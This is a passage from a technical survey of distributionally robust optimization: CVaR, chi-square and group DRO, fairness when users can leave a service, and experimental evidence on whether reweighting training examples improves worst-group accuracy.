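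Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the largest expected loss under weights capped at $1/\alpha$. It is therefore the loss of the worst subpopulation of share $\alpha$, as Duchi and Namkoong describe it. To compute it on a training set, one sorts the examples by loss and averages the worst fraction $\alpha$, counting part of an example if necessary. For the earlier losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4, CVaR is 0.85 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 1.4 at $\alpha=0.25$. Levy and colleagues also give the dual form, again with a cutoff $\eta$:

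$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\eta\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n(\ell_i-\eta)_+\Big\}.$$

The cap on the weights also limits the chi-square divergence. Since $r\le 1/\alpha$, we have $r^2\le r/\alpha$, and the average of $r$ is 1, so

$$D_{\chi^2}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P[r^2]-1\;\le\;\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P[r]-1=\frac1\alpha-1.$$

A chi-square ball of radius $1/\alpha-1$ thus contains every subpopulation of share $\alpha$ or more. The radius cannot be smaller, because the divergence equals $1/\alpha-1$ when the group's members all have weight $1/\alpha$ and everyone else has weight zero. Writing $R_g$ for the average loss of a group with share at least $\alpha$, we get

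$$R_g\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\;\le\;\text{chi-square robust risk at radius }\tfrac1\alpha-1\;\le\;\bar\ell+\sqrt{\tfrac1\alpha-1}\;s.$$

The last step uses the variance formula, which remains an upper bound even when some weights reach zero. It limits the average loss of a group with a 20% share to two standard deviations above the overall mean, and that of a group with a 10% share to three. Waterbirds on land have a 1.2% share in the Waterbirds dataset, so their limit is about nine standard deviations. *DORO* (2021) uses the first two inequalities to justify both CVaR and chi-square training when the groups are unknown.

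Despite these inequalities, a radius is not equivalent to a group size. A ball of radius 4 contains every subpopulation with a 20% share, but with 1,000 training examples it also contains a distribution that gives a single example a weight of 64. Duchi and Namkoong show that f-divergence robust risk is a worst case over mixtures of CVaR at different levels, and they describe linking radius precisely to subpopulation size as "challenging".

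In simple problems, training without group labels can find the same answer as training with them. Duchi and Namkoong consider making a single estimate for several groups, using squared error as the loss, when each group's observations scatter equally around a different center. If 80% of the population is centered at 0 and 20% at 10, ERM estimates 2. As $\alpha$ shrinks toward zero, the CVaR estimate approaches 5, which minimizes the larger of the two groups' expected losses.

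### Fairness when users can leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, applied the chi-square bound to services that retrain on data from their own users. One example is a speech recognizer that works badly for people with a minority accent. These users contribute little to the average loss, so ERM can leave their loss high. Some of them then stop using the service, so the next training set contains fewer of them and the next model works even worse for them.

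In their model, $\lambda_k$ is the expected number of users in group $k$, $\nu(R_k)$ is the fraction who stay when the group's expected loss is $R_k$, and $b_k$ is the number of new users per round:

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k^{(t)}\big)+b_k.$$

Even a fair start can be unstable under these dynamics. Suppose two groups of equal size have the values −1 and 1, the model is a single number, and each user's loss is the squared distance from it. The ERM solution is 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1. If a fraction $e^{-R}$ of users stays each round, a small imbalance between the groups grows by about 10% per round, because the ERM solution shifts toward the larger group, which then keeps more of its users. Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general condition for this instability, which depends on how strongly one group's gain hurts the others and how sharply users react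 to losses.

Their remedy is to minimize the chi-square robust risk in every round, with a radius based on a lower bound $\alpha_{\min}$ on the smallest group's share. They set the radius to $(1/\alpha_{\min}-1)^2$, which is 16 for a share of 20%, although 4 would be enough. Their proof bounds the distance of every weight from 1 by $1/\alpha-1$ and squares that bound, while the derivation above averages the squared weights. The squared formula gives too small a radius for a group with more than half of the population. For example, a group with an 80% share can have a divergence of 0.25, but the formula gives 0.0625. This is not a problem when there are at least two groups, because the smallest then has at most half of the population and its radius is large enough for all of them. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) and *Contextures* (2025) also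 use the squared radius.

Hashimoto and colleagues train the model by fixing the cutoff $\eta$, minimizing the average of $(\ell-\eta)_+^2$, and then searching over $\eta$. Any cutoff gives a valid upper bound on the worst group's risk, so they can tune $\eta$ like any other hyperparameter. They also prove that if the robust risk stays below a threshold, no group's share falls below $\alpha_{\min}$ in the next round, and the same radius remains valid. The threshold depends on how users react to losses, and Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

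A simulation tested the method on two clusters of users, each of which gained 1,000 new members per round. One linear boundary served both clusters well, but the best boundary for either cluster alone classified only half of the other correctly. Under ERM, the minority's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. Under robust training, it stayed at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets that an earlier study had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. Each crowd worker retyped tweets from one dialect and answered questions about the system, and the researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate how the user base would change. In the minority group, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures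 fell slightly in the majority group. Because the researchers assigned each worker a dialect, the answers measure how well the systems completed the tweets and may not predict whether speakers of that dialect would keep using the systems.

The assumption that users stay when their loss is low does not fit every service. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) notes that a loan applicant may stay after an approval, whereas a user of speaker verification may stay after a correct classification. A more accurate loan model could therefore drive some applicants away. Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, where the subpopulation that the opponent finds may differ from the groups that have suffered discrimination.

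A cluster of bad data can also look like a minority group. If 2% of the labels are wrong and a good classifier disagrees with all of them, these examples can take up a tenth of the weight in CVaR at level 0.2. *DORO* proposes an objective that can discard a small fraction of the data, chosen to minimize the robust risk of the rest. This may also discard members of a small group on which the model performs badly.

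### One weight for each group

If the developer can name the groups, all members of a group can share one weight, as Hu and colleagues propose. Let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$ and $w_g$ its weight. The group-level robust risk is

$$\max_w\;\sum_g p_g w_g R_g\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_g\ge0,\quad \sum_g p_g w_g=1,\quad \sum_g p_g f(w_g)\le\rho.$$

This is the earlier problem with groups in place of examples. For the chi-square divergence, the same algebra therefore gives the solution, as long as no group's weight reaches zero:

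$$\text{group-level robust risk}=R+\sqrt\rho\,\sqrt{\sum_g p_g\,(R_g-R)^2},$$

where $R$ is the overall risk. The added term is $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation of risk between groups. With individual weights, the penalty uses the standard deviation of all the losses, whose variance has two parts:

$$s^2=\underbrace{\sum_g p_g(R_g-R)^2}_{\text{between groups}}+\underbrace{\sum_g p_g s_g^2}_{\text{within groups}}.$$

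Here $s_g^2$ is the variance of the losses within group $g$. Sharing weights within each group removes this within-group variance from the penalty. If the whole population forms one group, no penalty remains and the objective reduces to ERM. If every example forms its own group, the objective is again f-divergence DRO with individual weights.

Hu and colleagues suggest several ways to form the groups. Grouping by label guards against a change in how common each label is. Grouping by subtype, such as influenza A, B and C within a "flu" label, guards against a change in the mix within a label. Developers can also group data by the time or place of collection, on the reasoning that data from the same situation are likely to become more or less common together. The radius sets how much weight differences between groups get relative to the overall risk. Cross-validation can estimate both quantities,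 so the developer can see how much ordinary accuracy drops with each increase in the radius.

### Two classifiers with the same error rate

Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the population. Classifier A errs on 12% of each group. Classifier B errs on 40% of the minority and 5% of the majority, which also gives an overall error of $0.2\times40\%+0.8\times5\%=12\%$. The table compares them under the 0-1 loss.

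| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 12% | 12% |
| Error in the worst group | 12% | 40% |
| CVaR at level 0.2 | 60% | 60% |
| Chi-square risk, individual weights, radius 4 | 77% | 77% |
| Chi-square risk, individual weights, radius 16 | 100% | 100% |
| Chi-square risk, group weights, radius 4 | 12% | 40% |

With individual weights and a radius of 4, the robust risk depends only on the overall error, so it is $0.12+2\sqrt{0.12\times0.88}$, or about 77%, for both classifiers. With group weights, the between-group standard deviation is zero for A, so its risk is 12%. For B, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.2\times0.28^2+0.8\times0.07^2}=0.14$, so the risk is $0.12+2\times0.14=40\%$, reached when the minority has a weight of 5 and the majority a weight of zero.

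The bounds that use no group labels are valid for both classifiers but loose, especially for A. A's error is at most 12% on every named group, yet its CVaR at level 0.2 is 60%. The worst subpopulation contains all of A's errors, which make up 12% of the population, and enough correct cases to bring its share to 20%. The members of such a subpopulation may have nothing in common except the classifier's high error rate on them. At a radius of 16, the value that Hashimoto and colleagues would use for this minority, the bound rises to 100% for both classifiers and is uninformative.

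Most of the looseness comes from variation within groups. For B, the variance of the losses is 0.1056, of which only 0.0196 lies between the groups. If every member of the minority had a loss of 0.4 and every member of the majority a loss of 0.05, individual weights would also give a robust risk of exactly 0.40 at radius 4. Hashimoto and colleagues expect their bound to be tight when everyone in a group has the same loss. A surrogate loss can come closer to this condition than the 0-1 loss, which must be 0 or 1 for each person.

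Group-level DRO can also select a classifier that makes more errors overall. If B's error on the majority fell to 3.75%, its overall error would be 11%, and both ERM and individual-level DRO with the 0-1 loss would rank it above A. Group-level DRO with a radius of 4 would still rank A above B, because A's risk would be 12% and B's would be 40%.

### Group DRO and its alternating update

With group weights, the chi-square divergence is largest when all the weight is on the smallest group, where it equals $1/\alpha_{\min}-1$. Once the radius reaches this value, the opponent can choose any mixture of the groups, so the objective becomes the highest average loss of any group, which is the group DRO objective. In the example this happens at a radius of 4, which is why B's group-level risk equals its error on the minority. On Waterbirds the radius would have to be about 85.

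Minimizing this maximum directly would mean computing every group's loss before each step and then training only on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and alternate between two updates. The algorithm picks a group at random, draws an example from it and computes the loss. It then multiplies the group's weight by an exponential factor and rescales all the weights so that they again add up to 1:

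$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q\ell},\qquad q\leftarrow \frac{q}{\sum_{g'}q_{g'}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla_\theta\ell.$$

The last update is an ordinary gradient step on $\theta$, scaled by the group's new weight. The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are unrelated to the cutoff $\eta$. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. A minority example with a loss of 2 raises the minority's weight to about 0.55. A majority example with a loss of 0.2 then lowers it only to about 0.545. Over many steps, weight moves toward the group with the higher average loss, and it moves back if that group's loss falls below the other's.

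Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, was unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that the expected gap between the worst-group risk of their own algorithm's averaged parameters and the lowest possible worst-group risk shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. The bound is also roughly proportional to the number of groups, so doubling that number about quadruples the steps needed to guarantee the same gap. A pass over the data with their algorithm took less than 5% longer than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

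Fixing the group weights in advance, for example in inverse proportion to group size, avoids the alternating update but may not give the group DRO solution. For convex losses and a convex set of models, the group DRO solution minimizes the weighted loss for some fixed weights, but finding those weights requires solving the robust problem. For nonconvex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which group DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.

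### Who names the groups

How well group weights protect against uneven errors depends on which groups the developer chooses. Suppose that A's errors are concentrated in night photographs, which make up 10% of each named group. If A errs on 75% of these and 5% of the others, its error is still 12% in both named groups, so its group-level risk stays at 12% for any radius. The opponent cannot raise the weight of the night photographs relative to the daytime ones because all photographs in a group are reweighted together. Individual weights with a radius of 9 do cover the night photographs, but they give a bound of 100%.

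Adding time of day as an attribute would reveal the problem, but every yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. Ten such attributes would divide the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds into 1,024 groups, with fewer than five images each on average. As the groups shrink, their average losses become less reliable, and the objective approaches the one that weights each example individually. The developer may also lack the information needed to define groups. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that many services do not ask users for sensitive demographic data, and that it can be unclear beforehand which groups need protection. Additional experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that group DRO can still work well with imperfectly specified groups.

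Some methods infer the groups from a model's mistakes. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) describes Just Train Twice, a 2021 method that trains a simple reference model and divides the examples by whether it classifies them correctly. A second model then trains on the inferred groups with a robust method. If B were the reference model, the minority would make up two-thirds of the misclassified examples but only 20% of the population, so extra weight on the mistakes would mostly benefit the minority. With A as the reference model, the minority would make up 20% of both the misclassified examples and the population.

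Methods that infer groups from a reference model's mistakes have their own weaknesses. If the model fits the training data too closely, it makes few mistakes, which leaves little evidence for inferring groups. The mistakes also include mislabeled examples. Nguyen and colleagues add that these methods usually have extra settings to tune. Without any group labels, the developer also cannot directly check whether the worst-off group has benefited.

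Nguyen and colleagues therefore try to reduce the number of labels instead of inferring them, though someone must still decide which groups to label. They train a network with ERM on examples without group labels, then retrain only its last layer with group DRO on a separate set that has group labels. The separate set matters because a large network can memorize its training examples, including those from small groups, so its features on those examples may be a poor guide to new examples. In one Waterbirds experiment, they used group labels for only 30% of the training data.

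Another approach leaves the groups unnamed but allows only the distribution of inputs to shift, so the probability of each label given an input stays the same. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that their formulation is more conservative than methods with this restriction, and Sagawa and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong on shifts of this type. The weight then depends only on $x$, so the opponent can exploit only differences in expected loss between inputs. Suppose that every input has a 12% chance of carrying the wrong label and A always predicts the right one. All of A's errors then come from label noise, and no reweighting of the inputs can raise its error above 12%, whereas weights on individual examples can raise it to 77% at radius 4.

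If the input fully determines the label, the restriction changes nothing. The classifier is then always right or always wrong on a given input, so the opponent can again put all the extra weight on the errors. Closing this gap requires a further assumption, such as that similar inputs have similar weights. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that smoothness assumptions could tighten the bound, but note that a suitable measure of similarity is hard to define for real-world tasks.

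## What reweighting achieves on minority groups and shifted data

Experiments with linear classifiers, first published in 2018, give conflicting results on whether f-divergence DRO helps in practice. Large networks raise a further problem, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss left to reweight.

### Linear classifiers under a changed mix

On eight datasets of 748 to 70,000 examples, Hu and colleagues compared ERM, f-divergence DRO with a separate weight for each example, and their own version with one weight per group. They trained only linear classifiers, using cross-entropy with an L2 penalty, and set the penalty's strength by cross-validation. The opponent could reweight the data within a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.5, enough to raise the share of a class from 20% to about 66%.

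The table shows each classifier's group-reweighted error, which is its group-level robust risk under the 0-1 loss on held-out data, with the same radius. The groups are the classes, and the errors are averaged over 50 random splits of the data.

| Dataset | ERM | f-divergence DRO | Group version |
|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
| adult | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| fourclass | 36.9% | 38.0% | 29.5% |
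| phishing | 7.6% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| 20news | 44.1% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| satimage | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| letter | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| mnist | 14.4% | 15.9% | 13.8% |

On "adult", where the task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds a threshold, individual weights did no better than ERM, while group weights cut the error by more than a third. f-divergence DRO had a lower average error than ERM only on "blood" and "letter". Hu and colleagues also ran four tests in which the groups were subcategories within each class, such as individual digits within the class of odd numbers, and f-divergence DRO did worse than ERM in all four.

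The gain on "blood" is unreliable. The error of f-divergence DRO had a standard deviation of 10.6 points across splits, compared with 2.4 for ERM. The gain disappeared when Hu and colleagues repeated the tests with a chi-square radius of 0.5, where f-divergence DRO had an error of 49.1% and ERM 47.4%. On "letter" a small gain remained, with the error falling from 26.5% to 25.6%. In the other ten chi-square tests, f-divergence DRO was at best 0.1 points better than ERM. The two sets of tests differ in difficulty as well as in the divergence, because the same radius allows a smaller shift under the chi-square divergence, where a group's share of the data can grow from 20% to only about 48%.

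The surrogate losses may explain why so little changed on "adult". Under the Kullback-Leibler ball, robust training lowered the worst-case logistic loss from 1.28 to 0.69, which is $\log 2$, the loss of a classifier that gives both labels a probability of 50%. The robust classifier's average loss was 0.65, compared with 0.33 for ERM, so its predictions had moved most of the way toward an even split. Its ordinary error was 15.4%, compared with 15.3% for ERM. Robust training had mainly made the classifier less confident, as in the earlier example with 80% positive labels. On "blood", the average and worst-case losses were both 0.69. When the predicted probabilities are so close to 50%, small differences between splits can change many predicted labels, which may account for the large standard deviation.

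Hu and colleagues suggest that the results may also have been poor because f-divergence DRO was too sensitive to outliers, but they did not test this separately.

Group weights beat ERM in 11 of the 12 tests with each divergence. This comparison favors group weights, because training and evaluation used the same groups, divergence and radius. A developer who guesses the wrong groups should expect a smaller benefit. Group weights also raised the error on unshifted data, from 15.3% to 18.7% on "adult" and from 17.5% to 34.2% on "letter" with subcategories.

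### Typed digits, dog breeds and crime rates

Duchi and Namkoong had more success with individual weights. In one experiment they replaced up to 10% of the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST with typed digits in various fonts, without telling the classifier which were which. They trained LeNet, a small image network, then fitted linear classifiers to its features, using either ERM or a chi-square ball. The largest radius in their results table is 100 in the scaling used here. By the formula $1/\alpha-1$, a ball of this size contains a test set of only typed digits if typed digits make up at least about 1% of the training data.

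| Typed share of training data | All typed digits, ERM → robust | Typed 9s, ERM → robust | Typed 6s, ERM → robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4% → 16.8% | 30.1% → 26.0% | 35.6% → 38.4% |
| 0.1% | 12.1% → 10.4% | 22.0% → 17.0% | 21.1% → 14.3% |
| 1% | 6.0% → 5.2% | 10.7% → 5.8% | 8.0% → 8.0% |
| 10% | 2.1% → 0.6% | 3.4% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.4% |

The entries are test errors on typed digits. Robust training lowered the overall error at every share of typed digits in the training data. The error on the difficult digit 9 fell by up to about 9 points, at a share between those in the table. On handwritten digits, the error rose by at most 0.2 points and stayed below 1%. In the top row, the training data contain no typed digits, so reweighting cannot produce them and the divergence ball gives no guarantee. The overall error fell only slightly there, and the error on typed 6s rose.

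Differences in the data probably explain much of the contrast with Hu and colleagues' results. Nearly every digit has a clear correct label, and a linear classifier on good features can find it. ERM makes errors on typed digits because they are rare, so giving them more weight can remove those errors while adding few on the other digits. This resembles the earlier threshold example, in which ordinary training missed a boundary that made no errors. On "adult", by contrast, every method had an ordinary error of at least 15%. Many of those errors may involve people whose income the recorded attributes cannot predict, and giving these people more weight cannot correct the errors without causing others elsewhere.

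A second experiment used photographs of 120 dog breeds, with 100 training images per breed. Duchi and Namkoong trained a linear classifier for each breed against all others and counted a prediction as correct if the true breed had one of the five highest scores. Robust training raised this accuracy from 28% to 38% overall and from 3% to 17% on the hardest breed. On the breeds where ERM did poorly, accuracy rose as the radius increased to 20 (in the scaling used here), then fell at larger radii. They caution that one would not expect a method meant to trade average accuracy for accuracy on hard cases to raise both. They suspect that reweighting acted as a regularizer here, as in the theory of small radii.

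Their clearest evidence that robust training reduces extreme errors comes from regression. They predicted the rate of violent crime in 2,118 communities from 122 attributes and measured the absolute error over 50 random splits. Compared with standard penalties on parameter size, chi-square training gave a similar or slightly higher median error and a much smaller maximum error. In a simulated regression with a 10% minority, the robust solutions had average and minority losses between those of ERM and an estimator that knew the groups. These results agree with Hu and colleagues' view that reweighting can provide real robustness in regression, but they don't show that it reduces classification errors.

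### Networks that fit every training example

The linear models in these experiments could not fit all their training data, but large networks usually can. Sagawa and colleagues examined how such a fit affects group DRO. If ERM brings every training loss close to zero, it has already minimized the group DRO objective, which is the highest average loss of any group.

They fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair. Blond men, the smallest group in CelebA, appear in only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images. They also fine-tuned the language model BERT on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so the smallest group is made up of sentences that contain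 such a word but do follow from the other.

With standard settings, ERM classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group. On test data, its average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI, but its worst-group accuracy was far lower. Sagawa and colleagues then tried two ways to stop the networks from fitting the training data perfectly: an L2 penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual, and early stopping, which ends training after a few passes over the data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data.

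| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Standard | Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | ERM | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Strong L2 penalty | Group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Without extra regularization, group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy over ERM on CelebA, and improved it by less than a point on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it improved it by almost 17 points, although both methods fitted the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues omit this exception from their general statement. With strong regularization or early stopping, the networks could no longer fit every training example. ERM's errors were then concentrated in the small groups, while group DRO's were spread more evenly.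 On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but the stronger L2 penalty did not.

Comparing group DRO with ERM under the same regularization exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because that regularization makes ERM perform worse. Sagawa and colleagues also tuned each method separately and stopped training when worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was then higher than ERM's by about 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI, while its average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower. This tuning required group labels for the validation data as well as the training data.

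| Tuned separately | ERM | Equal weight per group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

The middle column shows results for fixed weights, with no adversary adjusting them. Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often. On the two image datasets, this produced most of the gain over ERM, and group DRO's remaining advantage of 3 to 6 points is at most about twice its standard error. On MultiNLI, equal weighting did worse than ERM, apparently because it emphasized the smallest group too much, and only group DRO's adaptive weights helped.

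Even with a strong penalty, accuracy fell more between training and testing in small groups than in large ones. On Waterbirds the drop was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$ and $C$ is a tuned constant. This makes the opponent put more weight on small groups, whose loss is likely to be higher on new data. Under the strong L2 penalty, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. It also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by about 3 points.

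### Why the weights can stop mattering

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that long training can erase the effect of the weights. The result covers any method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training examples and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. This includes fixed weights, f-divergence DRO, CVaR and group DRO.

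The argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than training examples and the squared loss $\tfrac12(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$. With weights $q_i^{(t)}$ at step $t$ and step size $\eta$, training performs

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\,\big(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i.$$

Every step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, so the total movement $\theta^{(t)}-\theta^{(0)}$ is always a linear combination of the $n$ inputs, whatever the weights. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all $n$ examples, because the conditions $\theta\cdot x_i=y_i$ are $n$ equations for $n$ unknown coefficients. When the training loss goes to zero, the parameters must converge to this solution. The weights affect the path and speed of training but not the end point, because they do not appear in these equations.

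For example, a linear model can be trained on the inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$ with targets 1 and 3, starting with all parameters at zero. The third component of both inputs is zero, so no step changes the third parameter, and training ends at $(1,2,0)$. Keeping 90% of the weight on one example makes its error shrink faster but cannot change the result. Other parameters, such as $(1,2,5)$, fit the two examples equally well and would give different predictions for new inputs with a nonzero third component, but no weighting leads to them.

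The squared-loss result requires the training loss to go to zero. Zhai and colleagues prove that it does if the step size is small enough and every weight converges to a positive limit. CVaR and large chi-square balls can violate the condition on the weights because they give some examples no weight. The result still holds for these objectives if the training loss goes to zero anyway.

Very wide neural networks behave much like linear models. As the layers get wider, training can fit the data with smaller changes to each parameter, and the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting point:

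$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta^{(0)})+\big(\theta-\theta^{(0)}\big)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta^{(0)}).$$

This is a linear model whose inputs are the gradients at the starting point, so the same argument applies. For a fully connected network of width $w$ trained on the squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the random starting parameters, the eventual gap between the weighted and ERM predictions shrinks at least as fast as $w^{-1/4}$. Making the network 16 times wider halves this bound.

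Classification with the logistic loss needs a different argument, because the loss reaches zero only as the parameters grow without limit. For a correctly classified example with a large margin $m$, the weighted loss is about

$$q\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log q)}.$$

Multiplying an example's weight by 10 has the same effect as lowering its margin by $\log 10$, or about 2.3. This constant becomes negligible as all the margins grow. For linear models trained with example weights that converge to positive limits, the direction of the parameters therefore converges to that of the max-margin classifier, whose smallest margin is the largest possible for parameters of a given length. This classifier does not depend on the example weights, and ERM converges to the same direction.

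Regularization can break this equivalence between reweighting and ERM, but only if it prevents a close fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues show that if a wide network with an L2 penalty still reaches a squared loss below a small value $u$, its predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by an amount of order $\sqrt u$. They illustrate this with a linear model trained on six MNIST images, five 0s and one 1. ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO converged to the same parameters without a penalty and with a weak one, but not with a penalty 100 times stronger.

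This fits the CelebA and MultiNLI results of Sagawa and colleagues, in which group DRO helped only after they had kept the model from fitting the training data perfectly. Training accuracy need not fall much, because a strong penalty can keep the training loss well above zero while the model classifies nearly all the training examples correctly. On Waterbirds, group DRO with the strong penalty classified 99.1% of the training images correctly overall and 97.5% in the worst group.

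The theorem's two main assumptions are that the model is linear or a sufficiently wide fully connected network, and that training runs for a long time. ResNet50 is neither kind of model, and its 17-point gain on Waterbirds without extra regularization shows that reweighting can change the end point of training in a real network. Early stopping violates the second assumption. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but cite two 2021 benchmark studies, one of them WILDS, as evidence that reweighting methods still do not significantly improve on ERM in real applications.

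The weights would keep their effect under some other losses, such as one that falls like $1/m$ instead of $e^{-m}$ at large margins $m$. A weight of 10 then acts like dividing the margin by 10, which stays significant however large the margins become. For linear classifiers, such a loss makes the final direction depend on the weights.

An adversary that moves inputs, unlike one that only reweights examples, can raise the loss even when the network fits every original example. Sagawa and colleagues observe that the Wasserstein training of Sinha and colleagues keeps the training loss from vanishing.

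### Wrong labels attract the weight

When a model cannot fit every example, the opponent regains its influence but may spend it on bad data. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 training examples have the wrong label. A good classifier has a cross-entropy of 4 on each of these and 0.1 on each of the others. The wrong labels make up 2% of the data, but their share of the weight is much larger:

| Opponent | Total weight on the wrong labels |
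|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 2% |
| Chi-square, radius 1 | 16% |
| Chi-square, radius 4 | 30% |
| Kullback-Leibler, price 1 | 50% |

A radius of 4 covers any minority with a 20% share. The opponent would give 20 examples from a neglected group the same weights as 20 mislabeled examples with the same losses, but the effect on training would differ. A classifier can often learn a neglected group without doing worse on the rest, but it can lower its loss on a mislabeled example only by becoming less accurate or less confident on similar examples with correct labels. A large network can avoid this tradeoff by memorizing the wrong labels, and the mislabeled examples then no longer receive extra weight.

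The remedy in *DORO*, discarding a small share $\kappa$ of the data before the opponent chooses its weights, has this objective:

$$\min_{P'}\;\sup_{Q:\,D_f(Q\|P')\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\quad\text{where}\quad P=(1-\kappa)P'+\kappa P''\ \text{ for some distribution } P''.$$

Here $P'$ is the data that remain and $P''$ the data to discard. The examples with the highest losses raise the robust risk most, so they are the best ones to discard. In the example with radius 4, discarding 2% of the data removes all the wrong labels and lowers the robust risk from 1.27 to 0.10. Discarding only 1% leaves it at about 0.92, because even a few wrong labels get a large share of the weight. The result therefore depends heavily on $\kappa$, but a higher value also risks discarding small groups. On Waterbirds, 2% of the training data is 96 images, more than all the images of waterbirds on land.

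### Tabular data and tree ensembles

In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) ran a large comparison that included chi-square training, CVaR and the *DORO* version of each. They trained more than 340,000 configurations of 17 kinds of model on eight tabular datasets, with tasks such as predicting income, diabetes or repeat offenses. Two binary attributes, usually race and sex, divided each dataset into four groups. They applied each robust objective to a neural network and tuned the settings of both.

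Gardner and colleagues also tested tree ensembles, which add up or average the predictions of many decision trees. They found that these ensembles, though trained for average performance with no protection for groups, did as well as or better than the robust and fairness methods on overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap between groups. On three of the four largest datasets, the tree method XGBoost was significantly better than both chi-square DRO and group DRO in overall and worst-group accuracy. Only two methods had higher worst-group accuracy than the trees, the CVaR form of *DORO* on "Adult" and a fairness method on a dataset about crime, and neither difference was statistically significant.

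Because the robust objectives ran on neural networks, this comparison does not isolate the effect of reweighting. Trees already had better average accuracy on tabular data, and an advantage on every group would raise worst-group accuracy too. Still, a developer with tabular data could gain more by changing the model than by using a robust objective. Gardner and colleagues also found that the trees needed less tuning and computing power. The robust and fairness methods were less consistent across measures, so a model chosen for a low CVaR, for instance, could still have poor worst-group accuracy.

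Tree ensembles may not keep their lead. *Contextures*, a 2025 doctoral thesis by Runtian Zhai, reports methods for learning features from tabular data that can outperform XGBoost, but this claim is about general performance, not worst-group performance. The thesis also says that reweighting usually does "not work as expected" under distribution shift. Zhai was the first author of the 2022 convergence proof, so this judgment does not independently confirm the proof.

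## How each method does on the other's test

Reweighting can raise accuracy in small groups, and adversarial training can raise accuracy on altered inputs. To find out whether either benefit carries over, researchers can measure an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy across groups and on unfamiliar backgrounds, and they can attack a classifier trained with reweighting. So far they have tested adversarially trained classifiers in this way much more often.

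### Uneven accuracy across classes

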